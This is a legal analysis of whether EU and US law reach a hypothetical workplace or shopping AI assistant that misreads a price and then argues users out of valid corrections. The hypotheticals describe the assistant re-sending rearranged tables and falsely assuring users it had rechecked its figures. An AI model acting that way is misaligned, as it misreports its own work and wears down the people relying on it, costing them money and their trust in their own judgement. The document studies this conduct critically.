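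Authorities should normally consider the effect on an average member of the group that the system targets, which here might be employees who check quotations with the documents in front of them. A vendor would say that the average buyer rereads the quotation and stops arguing with the software. The invented experiment described earlier, in which the assistant's argument made more users drop a right correction than a neutral reply did, would be good evidence against that. It would not be conclusive, because the test is a judgement about how people typically react and has no percentage threshold.

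When a system tailors its influence to one person, an authority may consider that person instead. Assistants base every reply on the user's messages, which is an argument for considering the analyst herself. But this tailoring is modest, and the Commission seems to have more intrusive kinds in mind, such as messages that draw on someone's personal data.

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the Commission, persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it is open about the system's objectives and functioning, gives relevant and accurate information, and supports people's ability to evaluate that information. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

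The analyst's exchange fits neither description well. The information was wrong, and the repeated tables made it harder to evaluate. But the assistant disagreed openly, and the vendor gained nothing when the order went to supplier B. The Commission gives little guidance on influence that is open and mistaken and doesn't benefit the vendor. An honest but mistaken explanation of the €38 would fail the accuracy requirement, though the allowance for hallucination would probably cover it.

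According to the Commission, Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to people who are aware of an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist its effect. A vendor may argue that the analyst was not manipulated because she could see that the assistant was defending its ranking, but the recital largely rules that argument out.

Purposeful manipulation is still difficult for her to show, because she could have closed the window or reread one line of a quotation. The Commission's examples include background sounds that raise a listener's anxiety, which nobody can check against a document. Deception is also easier for her to show here, because the recital covers people who are aware of a technique and are deceived anyway. She knew that the assistant disagreed with her, but not that its latest table was the first one rearranged.

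### How much harm is significant

Physical, psychological, financial and economic harm all count. The Act does not define "significant", and the guidelines set no threshold in euros. Instead, they list factors to consider: the severity of the harm, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of those affected, and how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed.

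The manufacturer paid about 12% too much for the parts, which is painful but probably survivable for a company of 120 people. The loss is hard to reverse once the parts have arrived and the invoices are due, but it happened only once, and the victim was not particularly vulnerable. A regulator could decide either way. The threshold for significant financial harm is still unsettled. In its first annual review of the prohibitions, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission considers AI-assisted fraud and says that it needs to see how member states interpret the term.

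Many small losses do not add up to the significant harm the Act requires. The European Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but it also writes that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in every case. If an assistant costs 10,000 users €50 each, the total is €500,000, but no individual loss is material or significant. Akbulut and colleagues measured harms below the Act's threshold in their experiments partly because low-level harm to individuals may amount to large-scale harm to a society.

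The ban can apply if significant harm was reasonably likely, even if none occurred. For example, it could still apply if a manager had caught the error an hour before the order went out and the firm had lost nothing.

### Can a company be the "person" who is harmed?

The ban requires significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons". On the narrow reading, all of these are human beings, so the firm's €50,000 does not count. "That person" is whoever's behaviour the system distorted, which can only be a human being, and "another person" most naturally means another human being. The Commission's guidelines support this reading. In them, the Commission explains the ban as a protection of human dignity, autonomy and well-being, and describes those it protects as natural persons. It even quotes Article 5(1)(a) in one paragraph as referring to the "behaviour of a natural person",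 although the word "natural" is not in the text of the ban it reproduces a few pages earlier. It also wants authorities to interpret all the prohibitions narrowly.

The first argument for the wide reading is that Article 5(1)(a) omits the word "natural". The neighbouring ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), refers to "a natural person", so the legislature could have written the same in Article 5(1)(a). This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act elsewhere refers to any "natural or legal person", for instance in the rule on who may complain, so the legislature could also have included companies expressly.

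There is a better, practical argument for the wide reading. Only a human being can be manipulated, but the ban also covers harm to someone else, and people who handle large sums at work are mostly handling their employer's money. Suppose a chatbot impersonates a director and tricks a bookkeeper into transferring €2 million. If the employer is a sole trader, another human being has lost the money and the ban can apply. If the employer is a limited company, there is no financial harm under the narrow reading unless the loss reaches somebody's wages or savings, although the deception is identical. It is hard to see why the legislature would have wanted that difference. The Commission also counts material damage to property as physical harm, and does not require that a human being own the property.

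The narrow reading is still more likely, because it fits the most natural meaning of the words and because courts are reluctant to interpret provisions broadly when they carry very large fines. But the wide reading is reasonable, and a company that has suffered a serious loss has good reason to argue for it.

A middle course is to consider how the loss affects the people behind the company. The European Commission wants authorities to consider indirect harm as well as direct harm. If one family owns the manufacturer, that family more or less bears the €50,000 loss. If the firm recovered the money by cutting everyone's bonus, each of its 120 employees would lose about €417 on average, which is probably too little to be significant.

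The analyst's own harm avoids this problem. A reprimand or a few bad nights would hardly be enough, but losing her job might be, since the Commission's examples of economic harm include financial loss and economic instability. Causation would then be an issue, because her employer's decision to dismiss her comes between the assistant's replies and her loss. The Commission excludes harm that results from outside factors the provider or deployer could neither control nor reasonably foresee. The employer controlled the dismissal, so it could not rely on this exclusion, but a vendor would have a stronger claim to it.

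Causation is also a problem for the firm's loss, although a smaller one. The misread price alone would have cost the firm €50,000 if the analyst had never noticed it. Because she did notice, causation depends on whether the later replies made her abandon a correction that would have prevented the order. The vendor will also ask why nobody else reviewed a €460,000 purchase.

### Duties, complaints and fines

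If the conditions hold, the vendor and the manufacturer are each responsible for what they control. Providers must not market systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. The European Commission expects them to build in effective and verifiable safeguards where the harm is reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards are feasible and proportionate. It also expects them to tell deployers how to use the system and what human oversight it needs. If an assistant argues against valid corrections, the vendor could sensibly test it with both valid and invalid ones, make it reread the source whenever a user disputes a figure, and stop it from assuring users that its own answers are right. Compliance must continue throughout the system's life, so the vendor should repeat the tests when it changes the model.

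Deployers must not use a system in a prohibited way or bypass the provider's safeguards. A manufacturer that bought a standard product and followed the instructions bears little responsibility at first. It bears more if it added a standing instruction that the assistant should stand by its answers, or if it kept using the assistant unchanged after several employees had reported the problem. The manufacturer remains responsible for its own use, whatever the vendor's terms of use exclude.

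Anyone with grounds to think the Act has been violated may complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in each member state. That includes the analyst, her union, the manufacturer and supplier A. The Act expressly gives this right to legal as well as natural persons, so the manufacturer can complain even if its own loss does not count as harm. The authority can also act without a complaint. If the case has effects in other member states, the authority must inform their authorities and the Commission, and the Commission may end up deciding whether the practice is prohibited.

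The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion would risk up to €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 of the Act applies the lower figure instead. If the manufacturer turned over €20 million, its maximum would be €1.4 million. These are maximums, and any fine for one wrong comparison would be far lower. The manufacturer would receive none of this money as compensation and would need to claim under contract law or another basis for liability.

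### Enforcement so far

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but for most of that time authorities could do little to enforce it. The penalty provisions took effect on 2 August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and the rules on enforcing the prohibitions followed on 2 August 2026. In its May 2026 review, the European Commission reported that member states were still designating their authorities, well after the August 2025 deadline, and that there was no practical experience with the prohibitions. Any precedents are therefore likely to be found in national decisions from August 2026 onwards.

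The Commission also examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth fell under the prohibitions or came close enough for a detailed assessment, and the ones it discusses include emotion recognition at work, scams and sexual deepfakes. A case of a workplace assistant talking someone out of a right answer would probably not appear in the incident database, because it draws mainly on media reports and companies seldom tell the press about mistakes such as overpaying for parts.

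The Commission's treatment of sexual deepfakes still helps with the analyst's case, because it shows that Article 5(1)(a) requires a distortion of behaviour, however severe the harm. The Commission concluded that the article did not cover systems that generate sexual deepfakes, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything. The EU had to add a separate prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Paul, Weiss reports formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators into sexualised images, such as those from the Grok tool on X, but these concern different conduct and give little indication of how an authority would treat an assistant that argues with its users.

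### Whether the threshold is too high

Critics think the ban misses much of what conversational AI does to people. *Beyond Accuracy* objects to the high threshold for harm and argues that the Act overlooks output that misleads by sounding plausible rather than by being false. The Act does in principle cover harm that accumulates, but Krook expects it to miss harm that builds up over weeks or years of seemingly insignificant conversations. The Future of Privacy Forum, whose account is more descriptive than critical, also finds the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective.

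The ban is broader than some of this criticism suggests. *Beyond Accuracy* describes it as limited to manipulation that is intentional, subliminal and appreciably harmful, but subliminal techniques are only one of three alternatives, and distortion need only be a technique's effect, not its aim. The guidelines also acknowledge that accurate information can mislead if someone presents it in a distorting way. The objection to the harm threshold is much stronger, because someone who drops one correction after another can lose the ability to judge her own work without ever suffering a single loss that a regulator would call significant.

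The European Commission argues that authorities should interpret the scope of the prohibitions narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. Another argument for a narrow reading is that the ban covers marketing or using the system, so a finding against a vendor could affect every customer, including the many for whom the assistant works well. Fear of a fine could also push vendors towards assistants that give in to every objection, a risk with any rule that penalises persistence. A narrow reading would still leave other laws with lower thresholds, which the Commission relies on to deal with manipulation that does not cause significant harm.

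That last argument works well for consumers. It works for the analyst and her employer only if those other laws protect them, and consumer law was not written for either. The narrow reading of "person", which excludes companies' losses, therefore deserves more suspicion than the narrow reading of "manipulative". Excluding those losses protects nobody who has behaved well, whereas a strict definition of manipulation protects assistants that are right to disagree.

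### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Article 5 may not apply to the company that trained the underlying model, but that company has separate duties under the Act. The general-purpose AI code of practice describes one way to meet them. Digital Watch reports that the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025, that it is voluntary, and that companies that follow it get less paperwork and more legal certainty.

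The code's safety chapter concerns only the most capable models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Such a risk arises from a model's advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It may involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

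Ordinary office use falls largely outside this description. The analyst is one person choosing between two suppliers, and nothing about the assistant's defence of its table was strategic. The argument for coverage is stronger if one model runs inside office software at thousands of companies and tends to argue users out of valid corrections, because the same fault then reaches a very large population. But there would still be no targeting, and the fault would cause scattered losses across unrelated decisions instead of pushing people in one direction.

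The code could still help an investigator indirectly. Signatories have to assess their models for harmful manipulation, and a good assessment would include multi-turn conversations in which the model tries to change someone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues observe that the code, like the ban, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, whereas their method also measures how often a model uses manipulative cues, whatever the result. If the model provider shared such measurements with the vendor, they would be evidence of what the vendor could have foreseen.

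## EU consumer and dark-pattern law

EU consumer law covers much smaller manipulations than the AI Act's ban. Its main instrument, the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), defines "consumer" and "trader". Under the directive, a court or authority can stop a practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader was negligent or meant to mislead. This avoids two of the hardest issues under the AI Act, the threshold of significant harm and the word "purposefully". But the directive protects only consumers' decisions about products.

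### A shopper whom the directive protects

Suppose the shopper at home asks a store's chatbot which of two washing machines costs less over ten years. Machine A costs €450 and, according to the store's product page, €70 a year to run, a total of €1,150. Machine B costs €600 and €45 a year to run, a total of €1,050. The chatbot uses a running cost of €45 for both machines and reports that A is €150 cheaper. She tells it that the page gives €70 for A. It apologises, sends another table that still uses €45 for A, and assures her that she can rely on it. She buys A, which will cost her €100 more than B over the ten years.

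The directive applies to commercial practices, meaning anything a trader does or communicates in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The chatbot's replies qualify because the store uses them to sell washing machines. A practice can be unfair in several ways:

- It is misleading if it contains false information, or presents true information deceptively, about matters such as the price, a price advantage or the results to expect from the product (Article 6). Omitting or obscuring information that a consumer needs can also be misleading (Article 7).
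- It is aggressive if it significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence (Articles 8 and 9).
- Under the general clause in Article 5, it is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a trader.
- It is always unfair if it appears on the blacklist in Annex I.

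Unless a practice is blacklisted, it must cause, or be likely to cause, the average consumer to take a transactional decision that she would not otherwise have taken.

The rules on misleading practices fit the shopper's case best, because the chatbot gave her false information about a price advantage. The directive has no counterpart to the Commission's allowance for hallucination under the AI Act. In *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13, 2015), a Hungarian cable company told one customer the wrong end date for his billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice. It didn't matter that the company had made an honest mistake, or that the customer could have found the right date himself.

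The store's better argument is that the false figure did not deceive the shopper, because she had already found the right one. But the chatbot defended its answer with a new table and an assurance, which led her to abandon the €70. Without them, she would probably have bought B.

The general clause could help where a chatbot has said nothing clearly false. A store that never checked how its chatbot responds to valid objections has arguably fallen short of professional diligence, although the directive doesn't specify what that standard requires of a chatbot. Under Article 12, a court or authority can require the trader to show that its factual claims are accurate, and can treat them as inaccurate if the trader fails to do so.

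### Whether apparent expertise is a position of power

Undue influence matters mostly for replies that put pressure on the user without containing a false statement. Article 2(j) defines it as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The trader need not use or threaten force.

The directive does not define "position of power", but a chatbot that seems expert has some of the features one would expect of one. The shopper can't see how it reached its figures, it can produce comparisons faster than she can check them, and many people assume that arguing with an AI is futile. Its expertise is only apparent, but this makes little difference because people defer to a convincing impostor as readily as to a real expert.

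On the other hand, almost every seller knows more about its products than the buyer does, so if superior knowledge were enough, almost every seller would hold a position of power. The directive's rules on misleading practices also already cover the misuse of knowledge. "Power" more naturally means a hold over the consumer, such as a lender has over someone who urgently needs money. The store has no such hold over a shopper who can open another tab and buy elsewhere.

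Apparent expertise alone is therefore probably not a position of power. The case for finding one is stronger when the consumer also depends on the trader for the facts. Suppose a borrower tells her bank's assistant that it has miscalculated the remaining balance on her loan. The bank holds the only complete record of her payments, so she can't get a second opinion from another bank, and the assistant insists on its figure with the authority of the company that will collect the money.

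The trader must also exploit its power. A store that advertises its chatbot as an expert adviser and instructs it to reassure doubtful customers comes closer to doing so than a store that tells them to check the product page.

In May 2026 the DSA Observatory, a research project on EU platform law, proposed making the exploitation of "digital asymmetry" an explicit breach of professional diligence. This change would avoid the argument about power. The proposal also suggests that the existing wording does not clearly cover such asymmetry.

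### Whether repeated argument is pressure

The leading case on pressure is *Orange Polska* (C-628/17), which the Court of Justice decided in June 2019. Customers of a Polish telecoms company ordered by phone or online, and a courier then brought the contract and waited while they decided whether to sign. *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a post on the legal blog Recent developments in European Consumer Law, describes the Court's test as whether the trader actively forces the consumer's will by applying a certain degree of pressure. Such influence can be undue even if it is otherwise lawful.

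Having the courier wait did not meet that test on its own. Some further conduct had to make the customer uncomfortable or confuse his thinking about the decision. The Court's examples included warning the customer that he would get worse terms if he signed later, or that he risked contractual penalties or the suspension of his service. They also included telling him that the courier could get a bad assessment from his employer if the customer refused to sign.

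In each example, something bad will happen to somebody if the customer does not sign. A chatbot that sends the same table three times makes no such threat. But "confuse his thinking" describes a series of rearranged tables quite well, and Article 9 lists persistence among the factors courts must consider.

Repeated argument alone is probably not pressure, since the user can stop reading. It comes closer to pressure if the chatbot adds that the offer ends at midnight or that she will lose the discount if she changes the order now, or if she needs the chatbot to do something for her. Article 9 mentions onerous obstacles to exercising contractual rights, which could include a customer-service assistant that keeps disputing a valid refund claim and offers no other way to make it.

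Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice* summarises the ruling as requiring the trader or courier to apply the pressure "knowingly". This is probably not a strict condition, because Article 11 lets courts and authorities prohibit unfair practices without proof of intention or negligence. If it were, traders could avoid the rule by leaving the persuasion to software, at least until several customers had complained and the store knew what its chatbot was doing.

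### How much the average consumer can withstand

*Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, concerns influence that works through people's mental habits. An Italian bank offered customers a personal loan together with unrelated insurance and had them sign both contracts at once. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority found that customers widely believed they could not have one without the other. It fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*).

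The Court called this "framing" and held that it does not in itself involve pressure, even if it is likely to bias the customer's judgement, though it could still be misleading. *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) reports that the bank said it had made clear the insurance was optional, and that the Court left the final assessment to the Italian courts. For chatbots, the ruling suggests that a table giving a false impression is more likely to count as misleading than as aggressive, and that a general notice about AI mistakes will not automatically protect the store.

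The Court also considered who the average consumer is. The directive describes her as reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect. The Italian court had asked whether she was homo economicus, the perfectly rational actor of economic theory. The Court avoided that term but accepted that cognitive biases can impair her decisions. Even where there is a risk of bias, someone must establish that the particular practice would, in the circumstances, materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider that threshold rather high and expect national courts to apply it differently.

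The store could fairly argue that a reasonably careful shopper who has seen €70 on the product page would look again and trust the page, but earlier rulings that the Court cited in *Compass Banca* help the shopper. They accept that disproportionate emphasis on some of the information can mislead consumers even when the trader has disclosed everything, and that consumers may not understand the details of technical offers. Here, the two tables put a lot of emphasis on the wrong number because both use €45.

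An experiment comparing the chatbot's defence with a neutral reply would help establish the effect but would not be essential, because this test, like the AI Act's, is a matter of judgement.

*Compass Banca* also addresses remedies. The Court held that once an authority has found a particular trader's practice unfair, it may order a cooling-off period between the two signatures, unless a less intrusive measure would work equally well. By the same reasoning, an authority might order the store to make its chatbot quote the product page whenever a shopper disputes a figure. This would cost the store little and still let the chatbot disagree with customers who are wrong.

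### Why the analyst falls outside

Neither the analyst nor the manufacturer is a consumer, so neither could rely on the directive even if the vendor had deliberately built the assistant to wear users down.

Whether a buyer is a consumer depends on the purpose of the transaction, not on how much the buyer knows. A trainee ordering machined parts in his first week at work is not a consumer despite his inexperience, but a retired purchasing director buying a washing machine for her kitchen is. In the directive's preamble, the legislature excluded transactions between traders, acknowledged that some commercial practices may hurt business customers, and asked the Commission to consider whether those practices need EU rules. Member states may regulate them themselves.

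Treating the analyst as a consumer would not be enough, because dropping a correction is usually not a transactional decision. Suppose someone at home asks an assistant when her grandparents emigrated, corrects its answer and then gives in when it argues back. She now has the wrong year in her family history, but she has not decided whether to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of anything, or whether to exercise a contractual right.

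The user may go on to buy something from a company other than the assistant's vendor, as in the analyst's case, where the firm bought parts from supplier B. The directive defines a transactional decision as one about "a product", which could be any company's. But Article 5 concerns practices that distort behaviour "with regard to the product", which seems to mean the product that the trader is promoting or supplying. The directive is therefore hard to apply to a vendor that isn't paid when its assistant recommends other companies' goods. If supplier B or the maker of a washing machine pays for the recommendation, the vendor is promoting that product and this difficulty largely disappears.

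Sometimes dropping the correction is the transactional decision. Suppose a private subscriber tells the vendor's assistant that her plan costs €20 a month but she was charged €30. The assistant insists that €30 is right, and she stops asking for a refund. She has decided to pay and not to exercise a contractual right. The directive's consolidated text, as of 27 September 2026, expressly includes digital services among products, so her subscription counts as one.

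### Freelancers, private subscriptions and mixed purposes

A freelance translator who uses an assistant to check her invoices is outside the directive because invoicing clients is part of her trade. She is a natural person, pays for the assistant herself and has no legal department, but the directive's protection depends on the purpose of the use, not on bargaining power. If the assistant talks her out of a correct VAT rate, she is in the same legal position as the manufacturer.

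An employee who pays for her own subscription is a harder case. Suppose a bookkeeper pays €20 a month for an assistant because her employer's is poor, and uses it to reconcile the employer's accounts. Paying for it herself doesn't make her a consumer, and her job is arguably a "profession". But she runs no business, and she bought the subscription in her own name. National law may treat her as a consumer. Section 13 of the German Civil Code, for example, excludes people acting mainly for commercial or self-employed purposes from its definition of a consumer, and a salaried bookkeeper has neither purpose.

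Even if the worker is a consumer, the directive protects her only as a subscriber. She makes a transactional decision about the vendor's product when false assurances about the assistant's accuracy persuade her to renew, but not when the assistant persuades her to leave an error in her employer's accounts.

Many people use one subscription for both work and personal tasks, such as a teacher who plans lessons and holidays with it. The directive has no express rule for mixed purposes, but the preamble to the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 treats someone as a consumer if the professional purpose is not predominant in the contract as a whole. On that approach, a teacher who uses the assistant mostly for personal purposes is a consumer when she renews her subscription. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, sees the Court as continuing to apply the term broadly, which also supports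 treating her as a consumer.

The teacher can also argue from the definition of "consumer" in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It depends on the purpose for which someone is acting in the commercial practice, and that practice may be one conversation rather than the whole contract. If the assistant sells her a hotel room for her family, that conversation is private even if she uses the assistant for school most of the week. Both she and the vendor should therefore keep logs that show what each disputed conversation was about.

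### Dark patterns on online platforms

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions.

Unlike consumer law, the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns protects every recipient of a service, including companies and people at work. An analyst using an assistant at work would qualify, but the ban applies only to online platforms, and an ordinary workplace assistant isn't one. A platform stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. An assistant that answers one employee in a private window doesn't disseminate anything to the public, even if many companies subscribe to it.

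The result could be different if she had compared the quotations on an online marketplace for industrial parts, using the marketplace's own assistant. Article 25 would apply to the marketplace's interface unless the marketplace was a micro or small enterprise, and she could argue that the assistant was part of that interface. This is one of the few ways a dark-pattern rule could cover an employee's purchase for her firm.

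Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. As a result, it has a small role in dealings with consumers. The exclusion matters less for business users, because the directive does not protect them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, is only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions and may change it substantially. If they adopt it, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force. The directive remains the law until then.

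The proposal would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national legislation. It would keep the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist. Article 10 would extend the prohibition on dark patterns beyond online platforms to any trader with an online interface, including an ordinary web shop. Traders could not design, organise or operate their interfaces in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour.

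A new part of the blacklist would ban ten deceptive designs in all circumstances. They include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

The item on repeated attempts probably does not cover every assistant that keeps arguing, although its wording suggests it would. A correction is a statement about a fact, and the shopper who insists on €70 has not yet decided anything. The item would fit much better if she had declined an extended warranty and the chatbot had asked her three more times to reconsider.

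Another change, in Article 3(3), could matter more because it would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification of how the directive's interpretation has developed. A consumer would still not make a transactional decision by dropping a correction about her grandparents. But she would make one if she kept using the assistant because she believed its false assurance that it had rechecked its answer. She would have to show that, without that assurance, the average consumer would have been likely to stop using it, which is doubtful when the error is one wrong date.

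The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements with an EU dimension and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a vendor with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €120 million. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover data are unavailable.

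None of this would help the analyst or her employer, because the proposal covers only business-to-consumer practices, as its full title states. Sibony and colleagues call the short title a misnomer because the rules also cover offline trade. The regulation would therefore apply to a shop's printed leaflet but not to an AI assistant that employees use for work.

### Whether a conversation is an interface

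A chat window clearly counts as an online interface under the Digital Services Act, which defines the term as any software, including websites and apps. It is less clear whether the sentences in the window are part of the interface or content that it displays.

Dark patterns have usually been arrangements of buttons, defaults and prompts. A regulator can screenshot them and show that most users saw the same thing. A language model writes each reply for one user, and nobody at the company chose the words. If every sentence counted as design, the new rule would largely duplicate existing rules on misleading statements.

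But chatbot users compare products, place orders and cancel subscriptions by typing, so text does much of what buttons do in other interfaces. A company can obstruct a cancellation by hiding the button or by having a chatbot raise one polite objection after another, and it would be strange to prohibit only hiding the button. The word "operating" also suggests that Article 10 covers how an interface behaves in use as well as how it is laid out.

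Article 17 of the proposal, on addictive design, gives some support to both sides. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it lists certain AI interactions, alongside autoplay and endless scrolling, among the features that can encourage excessive use. The drafters evidently think a trader can design how a chatbot interacts with users. A vendor could reply that the drafters mentioned AI interactions there because the word "interface" did not already include them.

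The sensible approach is to treat a recurring pattern of replies, but not every individual statement, as part of the interface. The €45 in the first table is a content error. If replays show that the chatbot answers every objection with an apology, a new table and an assurance, regardless of what the product page says, the store is operating an interface that discourages objections. Vendors can test for such a pattern and change it, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible.

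The classification may make little difference to the shopper, since false statements are misleading wherever they appear. It would matter more to a consumer whom a chatbot wears down without saying anything false. Under the Digital Services Act, it would also matter more to an employee using a marketplace's assistant.

### Reactions to the proposal

Consumer and digital-rights groups wanted stronger rules on what traders may exploit. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist issued before the proposal, the European consumer organisation BEUC asked the EU to redefine the "average consumer" to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. It also wanted professional diligence to include fairness by design and by default. A vendor under that duty would almost certainly have to test how its assistant handles valid corrections before releasing it.

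The proposal would recognise that a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable, as well as age or disability. A tired or anxious customer may find it harder to keep disputing a figure, but the wording refers to circumstances grave enough to impair judgement, so tiredness after an ordinary long day would not qualify.

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the blacklist but objects that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from addictive features, mainly by finding an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. She also warns that an off switch should not become a defence for manipulation. Her point applies to assistants too. A vendor might offer a setting that makes the assistant reread the source whenever a user disagrees,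 but leave it off by default. The people most inclined to trust the assistant would then be the least likely to turn it on.

On the business side, the law firm Freshfields warned before the proposal appeared that new rules could ban features users value and overlap with the Digital Services Act, the AI Act and other recent laws. The overlap is real for a consumer chatbot, since the same replies could lead to proceedings under both the AI Act and the new regulation. The concern about useful features also has some merit, since it is useful for an assistant to hold firm when the shopper is wrong. But an assistant that has to quote the disputed figure from its source can still disagree with her.

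## United States law on deception, unfairness and dark patterns

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's ban on manipulative AI. The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, an older law that prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce, whatever the product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces it. Deception and unfairness are separate tests, and a practice that meets either is unlawful.

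The Act doesn't define "consumer", which gives the manufacturer a better chance than it has under EU consumer law. But neither the manufacturer nor the analyst could sue under Section 5, because only the FTC can enforce it. Suppose both are in the United States and the quotations are in dollars, so the manufacturer has overpaid by $50,000.

### Whether the replies were deceptive

The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) describes three elements. Something the company stated (a representation), left out or did must be likely to mislead people. It must be capable of misleading even a customer who behaves sensibly in that situation. It must also be material, which means that it would probably influence what the customer buys or how she uses it. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived, and a company's motive is irrelevant, as Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC policy director,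 notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026).

The assistant made at least two misleading statements. It gave supplier B's total as $380,000, and it assured the analyst that she could rely on the comparison. The vendor might call the assurance an opinion. The FTC generally leaves correctly stated opinions alone, but it acts against opinions that misrepresent their own basis. By apologizing and then giving an assurance, the assistant implied that it had gone back to the quotation, when it had not. A standard notice that AI can make mistakes would not necessarily help the vendor, since the FTC warns that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message.

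A vendor could also argue that it made no representation, because a model composed the sentence and no employee saw it. The three elements don't require a human author, but courts have rarely had to apply them to text written by a model.

The reasonable-consumer element is harder for the analyst to establish. When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react, so it judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. The vendor would argue that people who check quotations for a living believe the quotation over the assistant. The FTC also asks whether consumers had another source for the missing information, and the analyst had the quotation on her desk. The FTC's practice of looking at the whole course of dealing helps her. An employee who would dismiss one wrong table may reasonably start to doubt her own reading after three,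 particularly if the vendor advertises the assistant as a tool for checking suppliers' prices.

Materiality is the easiest element to establish, because the FTC presumes that claims about cost are material. The claim also need not be about the speaker's own product. In 2020 the FTC reached a $350,000 settlement with LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, over allegations that it sold positions in rankings it advertised as objective. If supplier B had paid the vendor for favourable treatment, the analyst's case would be much the same. Without a payment, the deception theory has to rely on the false assurance alone.

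### Whether she could have avoided the loss

Unfairness might cover an assistant that wears users down without saying anything untrue, because it doesn't require a false statement. Under the policy statement of the FTC (1980), which Congress largely wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

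A loss of $50,000 is substantial if the manufacturer counts as a consumer. The FTC also accepts that a small harm to a large number of people may be substantial. An assistant that costs 10,000 users $50 each would probably meet this test, though those losses would not count as significant harm under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act.

The case is most likely to fail on avoidability, because the analyst could have reread one line of a document she already had. The FTC does not take avoidability literally, since people could in theory avoid almost any injury by hiring independent experts to test everything they buy, which is too expensive for most individuals. But rereading a quotation costs nothing, and a company placing a $460,000 order can afford to have a second person check it.

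In its 1986 decision about Orkin, a pest-control company that had raised the fees on fixed-price contracts, the FTC asked whether customers had reason to anticipate the harm and the means to avoid it. The analyst had the means. She also had reason to anticipate the harm when she made her correction, which shows that she had spotted the problem. She no longer had reason when she recommended supplier B, because the assistant had persuaded her that there was no problem. The FTC says that most of its unfairness cases involve sellers who unreasonably create or exploit an obstacle to consumers' decisions. A false assurance is a kind of obstacle because it removes the reason to check.

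That is a respectable argument, but it would probably lose on these facts. In the invented experiment described earlier, 60 of the 100 users who saw the assistant's argument kept their correction, and a vendor would cite them as proof that a reasonable employee could avoid the loss. The FTC could reply that the assistant's argument made 25 more people give in than a neutral reply did, but unfairness depends on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the loss as well as on what the practice caused.

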